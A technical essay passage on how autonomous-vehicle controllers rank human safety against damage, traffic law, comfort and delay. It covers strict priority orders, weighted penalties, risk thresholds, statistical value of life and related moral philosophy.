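They also don't treat any situation as infeasible. Even if every outcome is catastrophic, they write, the vehicle "must keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option". To compare bad outcomes, a speed-limit rule can score each violation as the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed. Minimum-violation planning means choosing the manoeuvre that breaks the rules least, considering them in order of priority.

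Censi and colleagues prove that three changes to a rulebook never reverse an existing strict preference between outcomes: adding a priority between two rules that had none, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. They suggest that national regulations should ideally set the priorities after public debate. A legislature could then put human life at the top and let manufacturers add local and commercial rules at the bottom, where they could not outrank it.

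The original definition ranks outcomes, but a controller chooses manoeuvres, and each manoeuvre has many possible outcomes. Wongpiromsarn's version gives each rule its own threshold and its own way of summarising those outcomes. A rule can use the average, as in the table, or the conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of cases so that frequent harmless outcomes can't hide a rare disaster.

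The choice between them can change the decision. Suppose the controller measures each person's average harm in the worst 5 cases out of 100. In A, the shuttle hits the pedestrian in all five, with a harm of 0.10. In B, the average is 0.06 for the pedestrian and 0.02 for each passenger. In C, two of the five are head-on crashes with a harm of 0.50 and the other three are harmless, so the average is 0.20 for each person. If the top rule is to protect the most endangered person by this measure, the controller chooses B and swerves into the van, while putting people first as strictly as the controller that chose C.

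### Solving for one objective at a time

Ranking three manoeuvres is easy, but a real controller has far more options. Many controllers use model predictive control, in which the software plans the steering and acceleration for the next few seconds, carries out the first fraction of a second and then plans again. A three-second plan in steps of a tenth of a second contains 60 numbers, all continuously variable, so the software has to search for the best combination.

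The direct way to apply a strict order of objectives is to solve a series of problems. The software first finds the lowest achievable risk. It then minimises the second objective among the plans with that risk, then the third among the plans that also keep the second at its minimum, and so on. Each stage adds a condition, and twelve objectives need twelve searches.

Halder and colleagues ran this method on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planning software. It took 4.9 seconds on average, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 68 metres, and it found no plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. Their software generates random plans, and in the later stages it discards every plan that falls short of the results already achieved, which can leave none. A different search technique might fail less often.

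Solving in stages can also lead to a poor plan, because the early stages ignore the lower objectives. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues tested this in *Lexicographic Descent*, using simulations built from recorded traffic. In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the automated car and brakes to join a traffic jam. The car can respect its top three rules by either stopping behind the jam or moving into the free lane, but the lane change also serves the fourth rule, arriving on time. In all 15 variants of the scenario, the staged method kept the car behind the jam.

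Their own method keeps every rule in one weighted sum and shrinks the lower weights during the search. At first all the rules influence the plan, and by the end the top one dominates. This method changed lane in 14 variants and had the better result in 13 under the strict order, counting differences below 0.001 as ties. But its average violation of the top rule, which covers collisions and safe clearance, was 0.0038, compared with 0.00006 for the staged method. In one variant, another vehicle pushed the car onto the shoulder.

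How fast the weights shrink also matters. On a small test problem with 10,000 random starting points, a slow schedule always reached the best solution, while a fast one reached it from only 2.5% of them. Penlington and colleagues prove only that the search approaches points where no small change improves the top rule, and there may be much better points further away.

Wongpiromsarn's algorithm can start one stage before finishing the previous one. It divides the range of possible plans into boxes and calculates the risk at the centre of each. It assumes a known limit on how quickly risk can change between neighbouring plans, and uses this to calculate the lowest and highest risk possible anywhere in the box. The algorithm discards boxes that cannot contain the best plan and passes the rest on to the next rule. It can stop at any time and return a plan with a proven bound on how far it is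 from the best. However, halving the width of the boxes multiplies their number by four if a plan consists of two numbers and by 1,024 if it consists of ten, so the method suits manoeuvres that a few numbers can describe.

### Why no fixed weights reproduce the order

Combining the whole ranking into a single number and minimising it would be much faster. A weighted sum with a very large weight on human safety does this, and it works for a fixed list of manoeuvres. In the shuttle example, any weight above 26,700 euros gives the same answer as the strict order. But engineers have to choose the weight before they know what the emergency will be.

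For any weight given to safety, a weighted sum and a strict order will rank some pair of manoeuvres differently. At a price of one billion euros per serious injury, lowering the risk by 0.000001 is worth 1,000 euros. If the safer manoeuvre does 1,001 euros more damage, it ranks lower under the weighted sum but higher under the strict order. With a higher price, the same disagreement occurs at a smaller difference in risk.

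More complicated formulas don't help either. As Penlington and colleagues note, the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no function can reduce a lexicographic order on two continuous quantities to a single score. If such a function existed, then at each level of risk there would be a gap between the scores for no damage and for 1,000 euros of damage. The gaps for different levels of risk could not overlap, because every outcome at a lower risk has to score better than every outcome at a higher one. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction of whole numbers. But a continuous scale has more levels of risk than there are fractions, so no such function can exist.

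### Packing the order into one number

The proof depends on costs that vary continuously, so Halder and colleagues round each cost to a whole number with a fixed maximum. They store these numbers side by side in the binary digits, or bits, of a single number, with the most important cost first.

Four bits can hold any whole number from 0 to 15. If the second cost gets four bits, the first has to be multiplied by 16 to make room for it:

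score = 16 × first cost + second cost

A manoeuvre with costs of 2 and 15 scores 47, and one with costs of 3 and 0 scores 48. The first manoeuvre ranks higher, despite having the worst possible second cost, because its first cost is lower by 1. The score is a weighted sum, but the second cost can't outweigh a difference in the first, because rounding makes any two different first costs differ by at least 1 and the maximum keeps the second cost below 16.

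For the shuttle, risk could be rounded up in steps of 0.01 and damage in steps of 2,000 euros. A then has values of 6 for risk and 0 for damage and scores 96, B has 4 and 10 and scores 74, and C has 3 and 1 and scores 49. The controller chooses C because it has the lowest score. Risks within the same step round to the same value, so the differences between them no longer affect the choice, which makes setting the step width a safety decision.

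The costs come from rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually return to it". The standard measure records only the worst moment of a violation, so a car that pulls out to pass a broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane scores the same as one that pulls out equally far and never returns. Halder and colleagues therefore use a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration.

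Rounding makes the score change in steps, so search methods that follow a slope downhill don't work. Their software instead tries 1,000 random variations of a plan, shifts towards those with the lowest scores and repeats this 20 times with smaller and fewer variations. In the CommonRoad scenarios, it took 0.38 seconds on average, about a thirteenth of the time the staged method needed. Where the staged method found a plan, the two were almost equally good. Compared with five other search methods, the software's search did at least as well in 74% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the method, so the plan it returns is often not the best one available.

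A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 5 metres in 0.38 seconds. That time is too long for a controller that makes ten decisions a second, but faster hardware could shorten it enough. All the tests were simulations, which assumed that other road users would keep moving at a constant speed.

The rules in these tests also don't put people first. The top rule is to respect the car's own speed and steering limits. Avoiding collisions comes second, ahead of making way for ambulances, keeping safe distances, traffic law, comfort and the timetable. The collision rule has only two levels, "satisfied" and "violated", and it applies to all obstacles equally. If every available plan ends in a collision, hitting a pedestrian at 40 km/h ranks the same as nudging an empty van, and a lower rule breaks the tie. The paper notes that other levels are possible. A designer could split the rule in two, ranking harm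 to people, graded in several steps, above damage to objects, which would take a few more bits.

Halder and colleagues intend their planner for cases where ordinary planning has failed to satisfy every rule. Because the resulting manoeuvre breaks rules on purpose, they want a human operator or an automatic check to approve it first. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This fallback is reasonable when the road is blocked, but no such manoeuvre exists when a pedestrian has stepped out too close to avoid.

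### When ordinary weights do work

Weights on unrounded costs can still match the strict order in a particular situation. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions for this in convex problems. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two possible plans is also possible and has a cost no higher than their average. Choosing which side to pass a pedestrian on is not convex, because the midpoint goes through the pedestrian. The theory therefore covers adjustments to a plan whose general shape is already fixed.

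The penalty weight w sets how much the lower objectives must improve to offset breaking a safety rule by one unit. Suppose that breaking the rule by one more unit improves those objectives by at most g. If w is greater than g, the penalty for any violation exceeds the improvement, so the controller stops breaking the rule altogether, and increasing w further has no effect.

Many controllers use a squared penalty instead, because it is smoother and easier to compute with. A violation of size s then brings a gain of g × s and costs w × s². The controller does best at

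s = g / (2w)

which is above zero for every finite weight. Doubling the weight halves the violation but never removes it, because the first tiny part of a violation costs almost nothing. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that squared penalties have this defect whenever respecting a rule comes at a cost to the other objectives.

They then calculated suitable weights for driving situations from recorded traffic. In nine of the eleven types of situation for which the calculation succeeded, the weights for safety, law and comfort were nearly equal, or the weight for safety was about twice each of the other two. Engineers often set each level's weight at ten times that of the level below, but these weights often failed to keep the lowest levels in order. In two types of situation, comfort needed a weight of at least 89 to rank above progress, and the usual scheme gave it 10.

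Suitable weights also stop being valid quickly. No single set stayed valid throughout any of the 14 driving episodes sampled in the study. In one episode, checked every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 sets were still valid at the next step. A controller would need new weights at almost every decision, and calculating them exactly means solving the staged problem that the weights were supposed to replace.

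As a compromise, they tested a controller that uses fixed weights and switches to the staged method when a simple check suggests that the weights no longer fit. The check caught 55% of the lapses. The combined controller took a median of 6.1 seconds per decision, compared with 1.1 for weights alone and 10.9 for the staged method. These are unoptimised prototypes, so the ratios between the times are more informative than the times themselves. The combined controller also did better than the exact staged method in nine of eleven simulated scenarios. They treat this result as exploratory, but a plausible explanation is that choosing the best plan at each instant does not always produce the best journey.

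In the simulations, a controller with all its rules on one level let its vehicle overlap others in seven of sixteen scenarios. The staged method, which applies strict priority, eliminated the overlap in six of those and greatly reduced it in the seventh. But it introduced a small overlap in another scenario, and comfort violations rose to about seven times their previous level.

### A controller that runs in real time

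The same research group, at the Daimler Truck subsidiary Torc Robotics, had described a much faster controller in July 2026. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort nine kinds of rule into four levels: safety, traffic regulation, comfort and efficiency. Violations at these levels carry weights of 100,000,000, 100,000, 100 and 1, respectively. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. The controller may relax everything else, including the distance it keeps from other road users.

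Because the penalties are squared, the ranking strongly favours safety but does not guarantee that it comes first. With the weights used, exceeding the speed limit by 1 metre per second incurs the same penalty as coming about 5 millimetres inside the 3-metre buffer that the controller tries to keep around others. Exceeding it by 10 metres per second incurs the same penalty as coming about 5 centimetres inside. Intrusions this small matter little at the edge of a wide buffer, but a large enough gain on a lower-ranked goal can always outweigh a larger intrusion.

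The controller makes ten decisions a second. On a workstation, half of them took 28 milliseconds or less, but a few took far longer, up to 5.7 seconds. Stopping the search after 90 milliseconds of processor time and using the best plan found so far cut the longest time to 104 milliseconds. About one decision in eight reached this cut-off. The cut-off still does not guarantee an answer in time, and the controller has not yet been timed on the kind of computer that a vehicle carries.

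In 150 simulated scenarios built from recorded traffic, the controller complied with safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the human drivers in the recordings. Compliance with some rules fell more than this average suggests. For example, compliance with the rule against driving onto surfaces unfit for vehicles fell by 2.9 percentage points, mostly in the hardest scenarios.

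Giving all four levels the same weight, to test whether the ranking itself mattered, increased the shortfall against the human drivers from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Giving all four the highest weight produced a shortfall of 1.03 points, so the benefit came from the differences between the levels, not from heavy penalties alone. The controller also records how far it relaxes each rule at every step, so an engineer can reconstruct what it gave up and for what. It relaxed the collision buffer in 2.5% of steps and the planned route in about 17%.

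The controller in this design puts collisions with pedestrians and cyclists on the same safety level as collisions with vehicles and gives them the same buffer, so human safety has no level of its own. The rulebook that scores the results, however, ranks collisions with pedestrians and cyclists as more serious. The controller tracks only three other road users at a time and has no specific rule for yielding at pedestrian crossings. The simulator also supplied the exact position of everyone on the road, so the test did not cover cases such as a pedestrian hidden behind an advertising column until the last moment.

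### Controllers that learn the ranking

Some controllers do most of this work in advance. In reinforcement learning, software practises in simulation and adjusts itself towards actions that earn a higher reward. A simple reward is a weighted sum, with the same problems as before. In constrained reinforcement learning, harm is measured separately and its average has a limit, which engineers choose. The training process then sets the penalty for harm, raising it while the average is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. Li and Okhrin train their driving software with a separate measure of the risk to people.

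Lexicographic versions first identify the actions that are best, or nearly best, for the top objective, then use the next objective to choose among them. Wongpiromsarn describes a related two-level planning method that first finds the plans that minimise the average of the worst outcomes, then picks the one with the best overall average. Such methods usually need a model of how the world responds to each action.

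A trained controller reacts quickly because it no longer has to search through many plans during the emergency. But Halder and colleagues point out that learned planners typically lack formal guarantees. A limit on average harm is also weaker than a limit on the harm from each decision. A controller can meet a limit of 0.01 on the average probability of serious injury by exposing people to no risk in 99 emergencies and making serious injury certain in the hundredth.

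## What strict priority does when every option carries some risk

Suppose a passenger asks a driverless shuttle to take her across a large city. One route takes 40 minutes. The other takes two hours longer but follows emptier roads, which lowers the chance that someone dies on the trip by one in a billion. A controller that ranks options lexicographically, with risk to people first, takes the longer route. If the same choice came up a billion times, the longer route would prevent one death on average and add two billion hours of travel, or about 2,850 lifetimes of 80 years.

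Probability and harm both vary continuously, so two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, and the controller almost never reaches its second objective. Halder and colleagues therefore call strict comparison overly sensitive. It ranks an option with costs of 3.005 and 100 above one with costs of 3.006 and 2, although the 0.001 difference in the first cost may be negligible.

In a vehicle, such a difference is often just error. The injury curves and predicted paths used to estimate risk can be wrong by half or more, so a difference in the sixth decimal place is very weak evidence about which option is safer. Under a strict order, the controller still chooses by that difference and ignores delay and traffic law, even though it can measure them fairly well.

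### The freezing robot

A rule that forbade all risk would be worse, because the vehicle would never move. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that driving always carries some risk of collision, and that a planner that allows none encounters the freezing robot problem. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described it in 2010 for robots that move through crowds. The robot predicts where each person will walk, but its predictions become less certain the further ahead they extend. In a dense crowd, the places where people might soon be cover every way forward, so the robot rejects all its paths and stops.

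Many controllers predict where people will be using bell-shaped probability curves, which never fall to exactly zero. With these curves, every option carries some calculated risk, even on an almost empty street. A pedestrian 50 metres away, for example, has a tiny calculated probability of being in front of the bumper a second from now.

A rule that minimises risk does not ban every risky option, but it still tends to keep the shuttle from moving, because before a trip starts the plan with the lowest risk is usually to leave it in the depot. Once the shuttle is on the road, stopping is also dangerous, since a vehicle that halts in moving traffic may be hit from behind. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, also warn that a car can be unsafe because it drives more cautiously than people expect. They write that customers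 will give up only so much time for safety, even though safety may seem to rank strictly above efficiency, and that some would abandon a car known for arriving five minutes later than its competitors. If those customers went back to driving themselves, the extra caution might not protect anyone.

Better prediction eases the conflict between safety and progress. In one set of simulations, a car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within a set distance. A situation counted as unsafe if any vehicle had to brake hard. A planner that inferred how aggressive or timid each driver was typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half, compared with simpler planners that did not. Engineers still have to choose how to divide this improvement between safety and progress. Under strict priority for safety, all of it would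 go to safety, and the car would never change lanes if staying in the right-hand lane were even slightly safer.

### The same problem in moral philosophy

Philosophers know this difficulty from absolutist theories, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they might do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what such a theory requires when nobody can be sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the argument to every theory that gives one consideration strict priority over another. He finds three possible answers:

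- Zero tolerance: the priority applies whenever the probability of a violation is above zero. Almost every act carries some such probability, so the theory forbids almost everything.
- Maximal tolerance: the priority applies only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so it never applies. A controller on this principle could accept a 99% chance of killing a pedestrian if the benefit were large enough.
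- A threshold: the priority applies above some probability between 0 and 1.

The threshold fails when risks add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells an example from Jackson and Smith. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. The theory permits killing deliberate attackers and absolutely forbids killing people who pose a threat by accident. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 6% chance of being unaware of the danger. The marksman may then shoot either skier, but he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%. If the theory avoids this result by judging each shot separately, he may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that would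 hit both.

The same problem arises on a larger scale with vehicles. Suppose a regulator forbids any trip with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and a timetable contains a million trips that each fall just below that limit. The chance of at least one death is then about 63%. A company could therefore approve every trip separately, but not the whole timetable in one decision. Huemer makes this point about criminal courts, which can keep the chance of error low in each trial and still be almost certain to convict some innocent people.

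Jackson and Smith (2016), in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, also object that any particular threshold is arbitrary, since nothing in the theory explains why the limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2%. This objection carries less weight for engineers, who regularly choose limits that could have been slightly different.

### Replies to the argument

One way to defend a risk threshold is to apply it to a person's whole series of acts. Huemer objects that a jury that had convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent would need stronger evidence in its next trial. Likewise, a shuttle would have to drive more cautiously in the afternoon because it had passed a school in the morning.

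Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, propose a separate threshold for each person at risk. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 6% chance of being wrongly killed. The timetable is also allowed if its risks fall on different people. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war in several ways. One has a 10.1% chance of killing a single innocent person. Another destroys one of ten cities at random, killing a million people, each of whom had a 10% chance of being in the chosen city. With a threshold of 10% per person, the soldier has to destroy the city. On the road, a limit of 0.015 per person would forbid a manoeuvre that exposed one cyclist to a risk of 0.016, but allow one that exposed each of thirty people at a bus stop to a risk of 0.014. The second manoeuvre would seriously injure 0.42 people on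 average.

Another proposal is to ignore very small risks. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) develops this idea from earlier work by Chad Lee-Stronach. Someone could then drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache tablets despite the minute chance of a fatal crash. But the result depends on how finely the possible outcomes are divided. Suppose ten of ten million identical pills are poisoned, and a rule ignores any outcome less likely than one in five million. "The friend takes a poisoned pill" has a probability of one in a million, so it counts. But if taking each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the rule ignores them all. A controller that ignored improbable collisions could miss a real danger in the same way, by dividing it among many pedestrians or moments.

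Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal they are, meaning how much explanation they would need if they happened. Dividing an outcome doesn't make its parts more abnormal, because drawing one particular poisoned pill from the pile needs no more explanation than drawing any other pill. The distinction makes sense on the road, where it is normal for a child to run out between parked cars but abnormal for two separate braking systems to fail at once. But a controller would need to rank the abnormality of everything it might encounter, and that ranking is much harder to compute than a probability.

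Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend strict priorities using finite numbers. They cap the total weight of lesser harms and value a life above that cap. Suppose a death counts as a million units of harm and delay, however long, never counts as more than 100. No delay could then justify a risk of death above one in 10,000, but a long enough delay could justify a smaller risk, so the passenger would get the 40-minute route. Smith objects that under such a cap, people's wellbeing counts unequally. If a delayed shuttle already has a hundred people waiting, the delay to the next person counts for almost nothing.

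Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why a single scale of value causes trouble for strict priority. If some benefit can outweigh a small risk, then a larger benefit seemingly should outweigh a larger risk, which absolutists deny. Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, gives outcomes a separate "duty value" and uses it to filter out some acts. Engineers have reached similar designs for practical reasons.

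### Treating close risks as ties

The obvious engineering fix is to add a tolerance, so that two risks count as equal if they differ by less than a set amount. With a tolerance of 0.010, none of the following three manoeuvres ranks best.

| Manoeuvre | Risk | Delay | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.030 | 30 seconds | L, which ties on risk and is faster |
| L | 0.038 | 20 seconds | M, which ties on risk and is faster |
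| M | 0.046 | 10 seconds | K, which is safer by more than the tolerance |

The controller's choice then depends on the order it compares the options. If it compares K with L first and then the winner with M, it chooses M, the most dangerous of the three. If it starts with L and M, it chooses K, and if it starts with K and M, it chooses L. A controller that kept its current plan until a better one appeared could switch from K to L to M and back to K even though nothing on the road had changed.

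A smaller tolerance only shrinks the steps of the cycle. Suppose instead that all close risks tie and that ties carry over, so that if K ties with L and L with M, then K also ties with M. A chain of small steps would then connect a risk of 0.030 to a risk of 1, and the controller would treat certain injury as no worse than a 0.030 risk of it. Any workable rule therefore has to rank some very close risks differently.

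Engineers can instead measure the tolerance from the lowest risk available. K has the lowest risk, 0.030, so every option up to 0.040 remains eligible, and the controller chooses L because it is faster than K. This rule cannot produce a cycle within one set of options. But suppose the controller also finds a manoeuvre N, with a risk of 0.026 and a delay of 90 seconds. The limit drops to 0.036, which excludes L, and the controller chooses K. Finding N changed the decision even though the controller did not choose N. This breaks a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the axioms of rational choice, that an option acceptable in a large set should remain acceptable when other options disappear. This matters in practice for planners that generate candidates at random, because they work with a different set in every planning cycle.

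Fixed bands avoid both difficulties. Halder and colleagues already use them when they round each cost to a whole number, and the bands need not be equally wide. They suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall into the same band, while exceeding it by 10 km/h belongs in a worse one. Because whole numbers have a consistent order, no cycle can arise, and adding an option cannot change how two others compare.

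The drawback of bands is that the choice can depend on where their edges fall. Suppose the bands are 0.010 wide, with edges at 0.030 and 0.040, and a risk exactly on an edge belongs to the lower band. Risks of 0.0300 and 0.0301 differ by only 0.0001 but fall into different bands, so the controller chooses the lower risk however much delay it causes. Risks of 0.0301 and 0.0400 fall into the same band, so the controller ignores a difference 99 times as large. With edges at 0.028, 0.038 and 0.048, K and L tie and the controller chooses L. If every edge moves down by 0.001, K is alone in the lowest occupied band and the controller chooses it.

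Bands would usually spare the passenger her two-hour detour, because both routes would fall into the same band. But if one band ended at a risk of one in a million and the routes fell on either side of that edge, the controller would again choose the long route to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Such cases would be rare, so bands are a real improvement on a strict order, but estimates that fluctuate around an edge could still make a controller reverse its decision several times a second.

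### A maximum acceptable risk

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues uses a single edge and keeps counting risk on both sides of it. It sorts candidate paths into four levels of validity, partly according to whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and always chooses from the highest level available. When valid paths exist, the planner gives each one a total cost:

total = risk cost + comfort cost + mobility cost

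Below the threshold, the controller weighs risk against comfort and mobility. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the threshold and staying behind would not, the vehicle stays behind, however slow the cyclist is. When no valid path remains, the controller ignores comfort and mobility and minimises the risk cost alone until a valid path is available again.

This design gets the shuttle out of the depot and prevents the two-hour detour, provided that both routes are below the threshold and the weights are reasonable. It also switches the priority of human safety on and off, which can look inconsistent. Suppose the threshold is ten in a million. In dry weather, staying behind the cyclist carries a risk of one in a million and overtaking carries nine, so both are allowed, and the weights favour overtaking because it saves 40 seconds. Rain then adds three in a million to both risks, which raises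 overtaking to twelve, so the controller stays behind. The decision changes even though overtaking adds the same risk, eight in a million, and saves the same time in both cases.

Whether this is coherent depends on the threshold's purpose. If it protects each person's claim not to bear more than a certain amount of risk, it makes sense to refuse an addition that takes someone over the limit. If it is meant to prevent as many injuries as possible for the time lost, switching at the threshold makes no sense, because an added risk of eight in a million causes the same expected harm in rain as in sunshine.

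Engineers have a better defence of the switch. In ordinary driving, strict priority could add hours to every trip, but in an emergency, ignoring the lower goals for a moment usually adds only a few seconds and a repair bill. The switch is also close to the German Road Traffic Act, which gives human life the highest priority only when some harm is unavoidable.

The weakness of this defence is that many emergencies begin with earlier decisions. The bus could not stop for the pedestrian because it passed the advertising column too fast. Its controller had chosen that speed while every option was still valid and punctuality still counted. A controller can therefore put life first once a pedestrian appears and still have made the collision much more likely by trading a little safety for time beforehand.

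Choosing the threshold also sets an implicit price on injury. Suppose a higher threshold lets a fleet overtake a million more times a year, and each time saves one passenger 30 seconds but adds a two-in-a-million risk of serious injury. The fleet saves about 8,300 hours and seriously injures two more people. If an hour is worth 20 dollars, whoever raised the threshold has accepted one serious injury for every 83,000 dollars of time saved. Once a risk exceeds the threshold, the price jumps from the one implied by the weights to infinity, so no amount of time saved can justify the risk.

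Geisslinger and colleagues leave both the threshold and the weights open. They note that speed limits and safe distances already imply such a threshold, and that the safety of human drivers gives a first indication of where to set one, although the public will probably demand much more safety from a machine. They want society to agree on the values, which would be easier if people could see the trade-offs behind them.

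### Putting a stated price on risk

The alternative is to state the price openly. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that prevent one death among them on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, the value is $13.2 million. The US Department of Transportation set this figure, in 2023 prices, for judging whether safety measures are worth their cost, and revises it as prices and incomes change.

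With this figure, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of death is worth 1.3 cents. At 20 dollars an hour, the two hours saved by the 40-minute route are worth 40 dollars, so the controller takes that route. It would accept a delay of up to about two and a half seconds for that much extra safety. Choosing the longer route would imply a value of 40 billion dollars per life.

The same price also works in many emergencies. The department values a grade 3 injury, the mildest that the harm scale counts as serious, at 10.5% of a death, or about 1.4 million dollars. In the earlier shuttle emergency, the controller chose the safest manoeuvre at any value above 26,700 euros, far below the department's figure. A single stated price therefore leads to the same choice as strict priority in that emergency and a reasonable choice on the long trip, without cycles or a switch.

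Huemer, a philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with a finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. W can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it, which keeps most of what people want from an absolute rule. He doubts that anyone has evidence for preferring the absolute version to this one.

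The main obstacle to using the official price is legal. In the version of the shuttle emergency where crossing the centre line has an expected damage of 80,000 euros, that price is too low to make the controller cross. The controller would instead swerve into the parked van, which saves 60,000 euros but puts people in more danger. This is hard to reconcile with the priority that German and European law give to human life.

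The value of a statistical life also comes from small risks spread over many people. Someone who would pay $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying would not accept $13.2 million for certain death, and most people want far more compensation per unit of risk as the risk grows. The value is therefore better suited to choosing a route or cruising speed than to choosing what to do in the last second before a collision, when one particular pedestrian may face a 60% chance of being hit. It also depends on what people can afford, so a vehicle that used national figures would protect pedestrians less in a poorer country.

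Putting a price on a risk does not settle whether it is fair to impose it, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian who never rides in the shuttle could be endangered when it overtakes, while its passengers save time. Limiting the risk to each person, as well as pricing it, would give her some protection but would bring back the jump at the threshold.

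Regulators could instead set the price far above the official figure. At a hundred times that figure, the controller would still take the 40-minute route, and it would cross the centre line even if the expected damage were 80,000 euros. But it would also accept a delay of about four minutes for every one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of death. The controller could often make that trade on ordinary trips by driving more slowly or waiting longer at junctions, so a price high enough to satisfy the law in emergencies could bring everyday traffic close to a standstill.

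## Whose safety counts: passengers, bystanders and numbers of people

Giving human life the highest priority means the shuttle should hit an empty van rather than a pedestrian, but it doesn't determine how the shuttle should choose between people. In the shuttle emergency, a pedestrian has stepped into the lane, two belted passengers are on board, and a driver is approaching on the other side of the road. A controller can rank the safety of all four people above damage, traffic law and delay and still choose any of the three manoeuvres, depending on how it combines the risks to each person.

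| What the controller minimises | A: brake in lane | B: swerve into the parked van | C: cross the centre line | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk to the passengers | 0 | 0.036 | 0.020 | A |
| Total risk to everyone else | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0.010 | B |
| Total risk to all four people | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.030 | C |
| Worst possible injury, whatever its probability | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | B |

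Putting passengers first leaves the pedestrian with all the risk. Minimising the total risk halves it but exposes the approaching driver, who would be in no danger if the shuttle stayed in its lane. Minimising the worst injury rules out C because a head-on crash would cause the most serious injuries, even though the chance of one is only one in fifty.

### Four principles in one cost

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues combines several such rules. Its risk cost is a weighted sum of four terms, each standing for a view of how to distribute risk fairly:

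J_Risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

The first term follows what they call the Bayes principle, which is to minimise the overall risk. With n road users, it is their average risk:

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

An average can look good while one person bears nearly all the danger. The equality principle therefore adds up the differences in risk between every pair of road users and divides by the number of pairs:

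J_E = sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs / number of pairs

Used alone, the equality term would give a perfect score of zero to a manoeuvre that exposed all four people to a risk of 0.060. It would rank this above manoeuvre A, which exposes only the pedestrian to that risk, even though three people would be worse off and nobody better off. The average-risk term counts against such a manoeuvre, but the two terms together would still favour it over A if equality had more than one and a half times the weight of average risk.

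The maximin principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls, gives priority to the worst-off. They take this to mean the person who would suffer the greatest harm H, however unlikely the collision:

J_M = (largest H)^γ

The exponent γ is at least 1. Harm lies between 0 and 1, so a higher exponent shrinks the term. Otherwise the term would be far larger than the others, because it leaves out the low probability of most collisions. "Worst-off" could also mean the person with the highest risk, and a controller that minimised the highest individual risk would choose C instead of B.

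The next table applies the three terms to the shuttle, counting each person separately and setting γ to 1.

| Term | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, J_B | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Worst harm, J_M | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.500 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.145 | 0.081 | 0.513 |

C is best on the first two terms, but the third, the worst-harm term, outweighs them, so the controller swerves into the van. It would do the same if the chance of a head-on crash were one in a million. With γ above about 6.8, the worst-harm term becomes so small that the controller chooses C. Who gets hurt can therefore depend on the value of γ, an exponent that few members of the public would ever hear of.

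### Taking responsibility into account

The last term, J_R, reduces the weight of people who helped to cause the danger. Each road user gets a responsibility rᵢ, which can be zero or more but always stays below 1:

J_R = r₁ × R₁ + r₂ × R₂ + … + rₙ × Rₙ

The planner subtracts this from the average risk, so a responsible person's safety gets less weight, but never zero. This works only if J_R is divided by n, as J_B is, but the published formula omits that division. Without it, a pedestrian with a responsibility of 0.5 in a group of four would have a negative weight, and the average-risk part of the cost would fall as the risk to them rose.

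Suppose the pedestrian ignored a red light and the designers set r at 0.5. The pedestrian's risk of 0.060 in manoeuvre A then counts as 0.030, which makes the average risk of A equal to that of C. With a higher r, A would have the lower average risk. The equality and worst-harm terms would still count the pedestrian in full.

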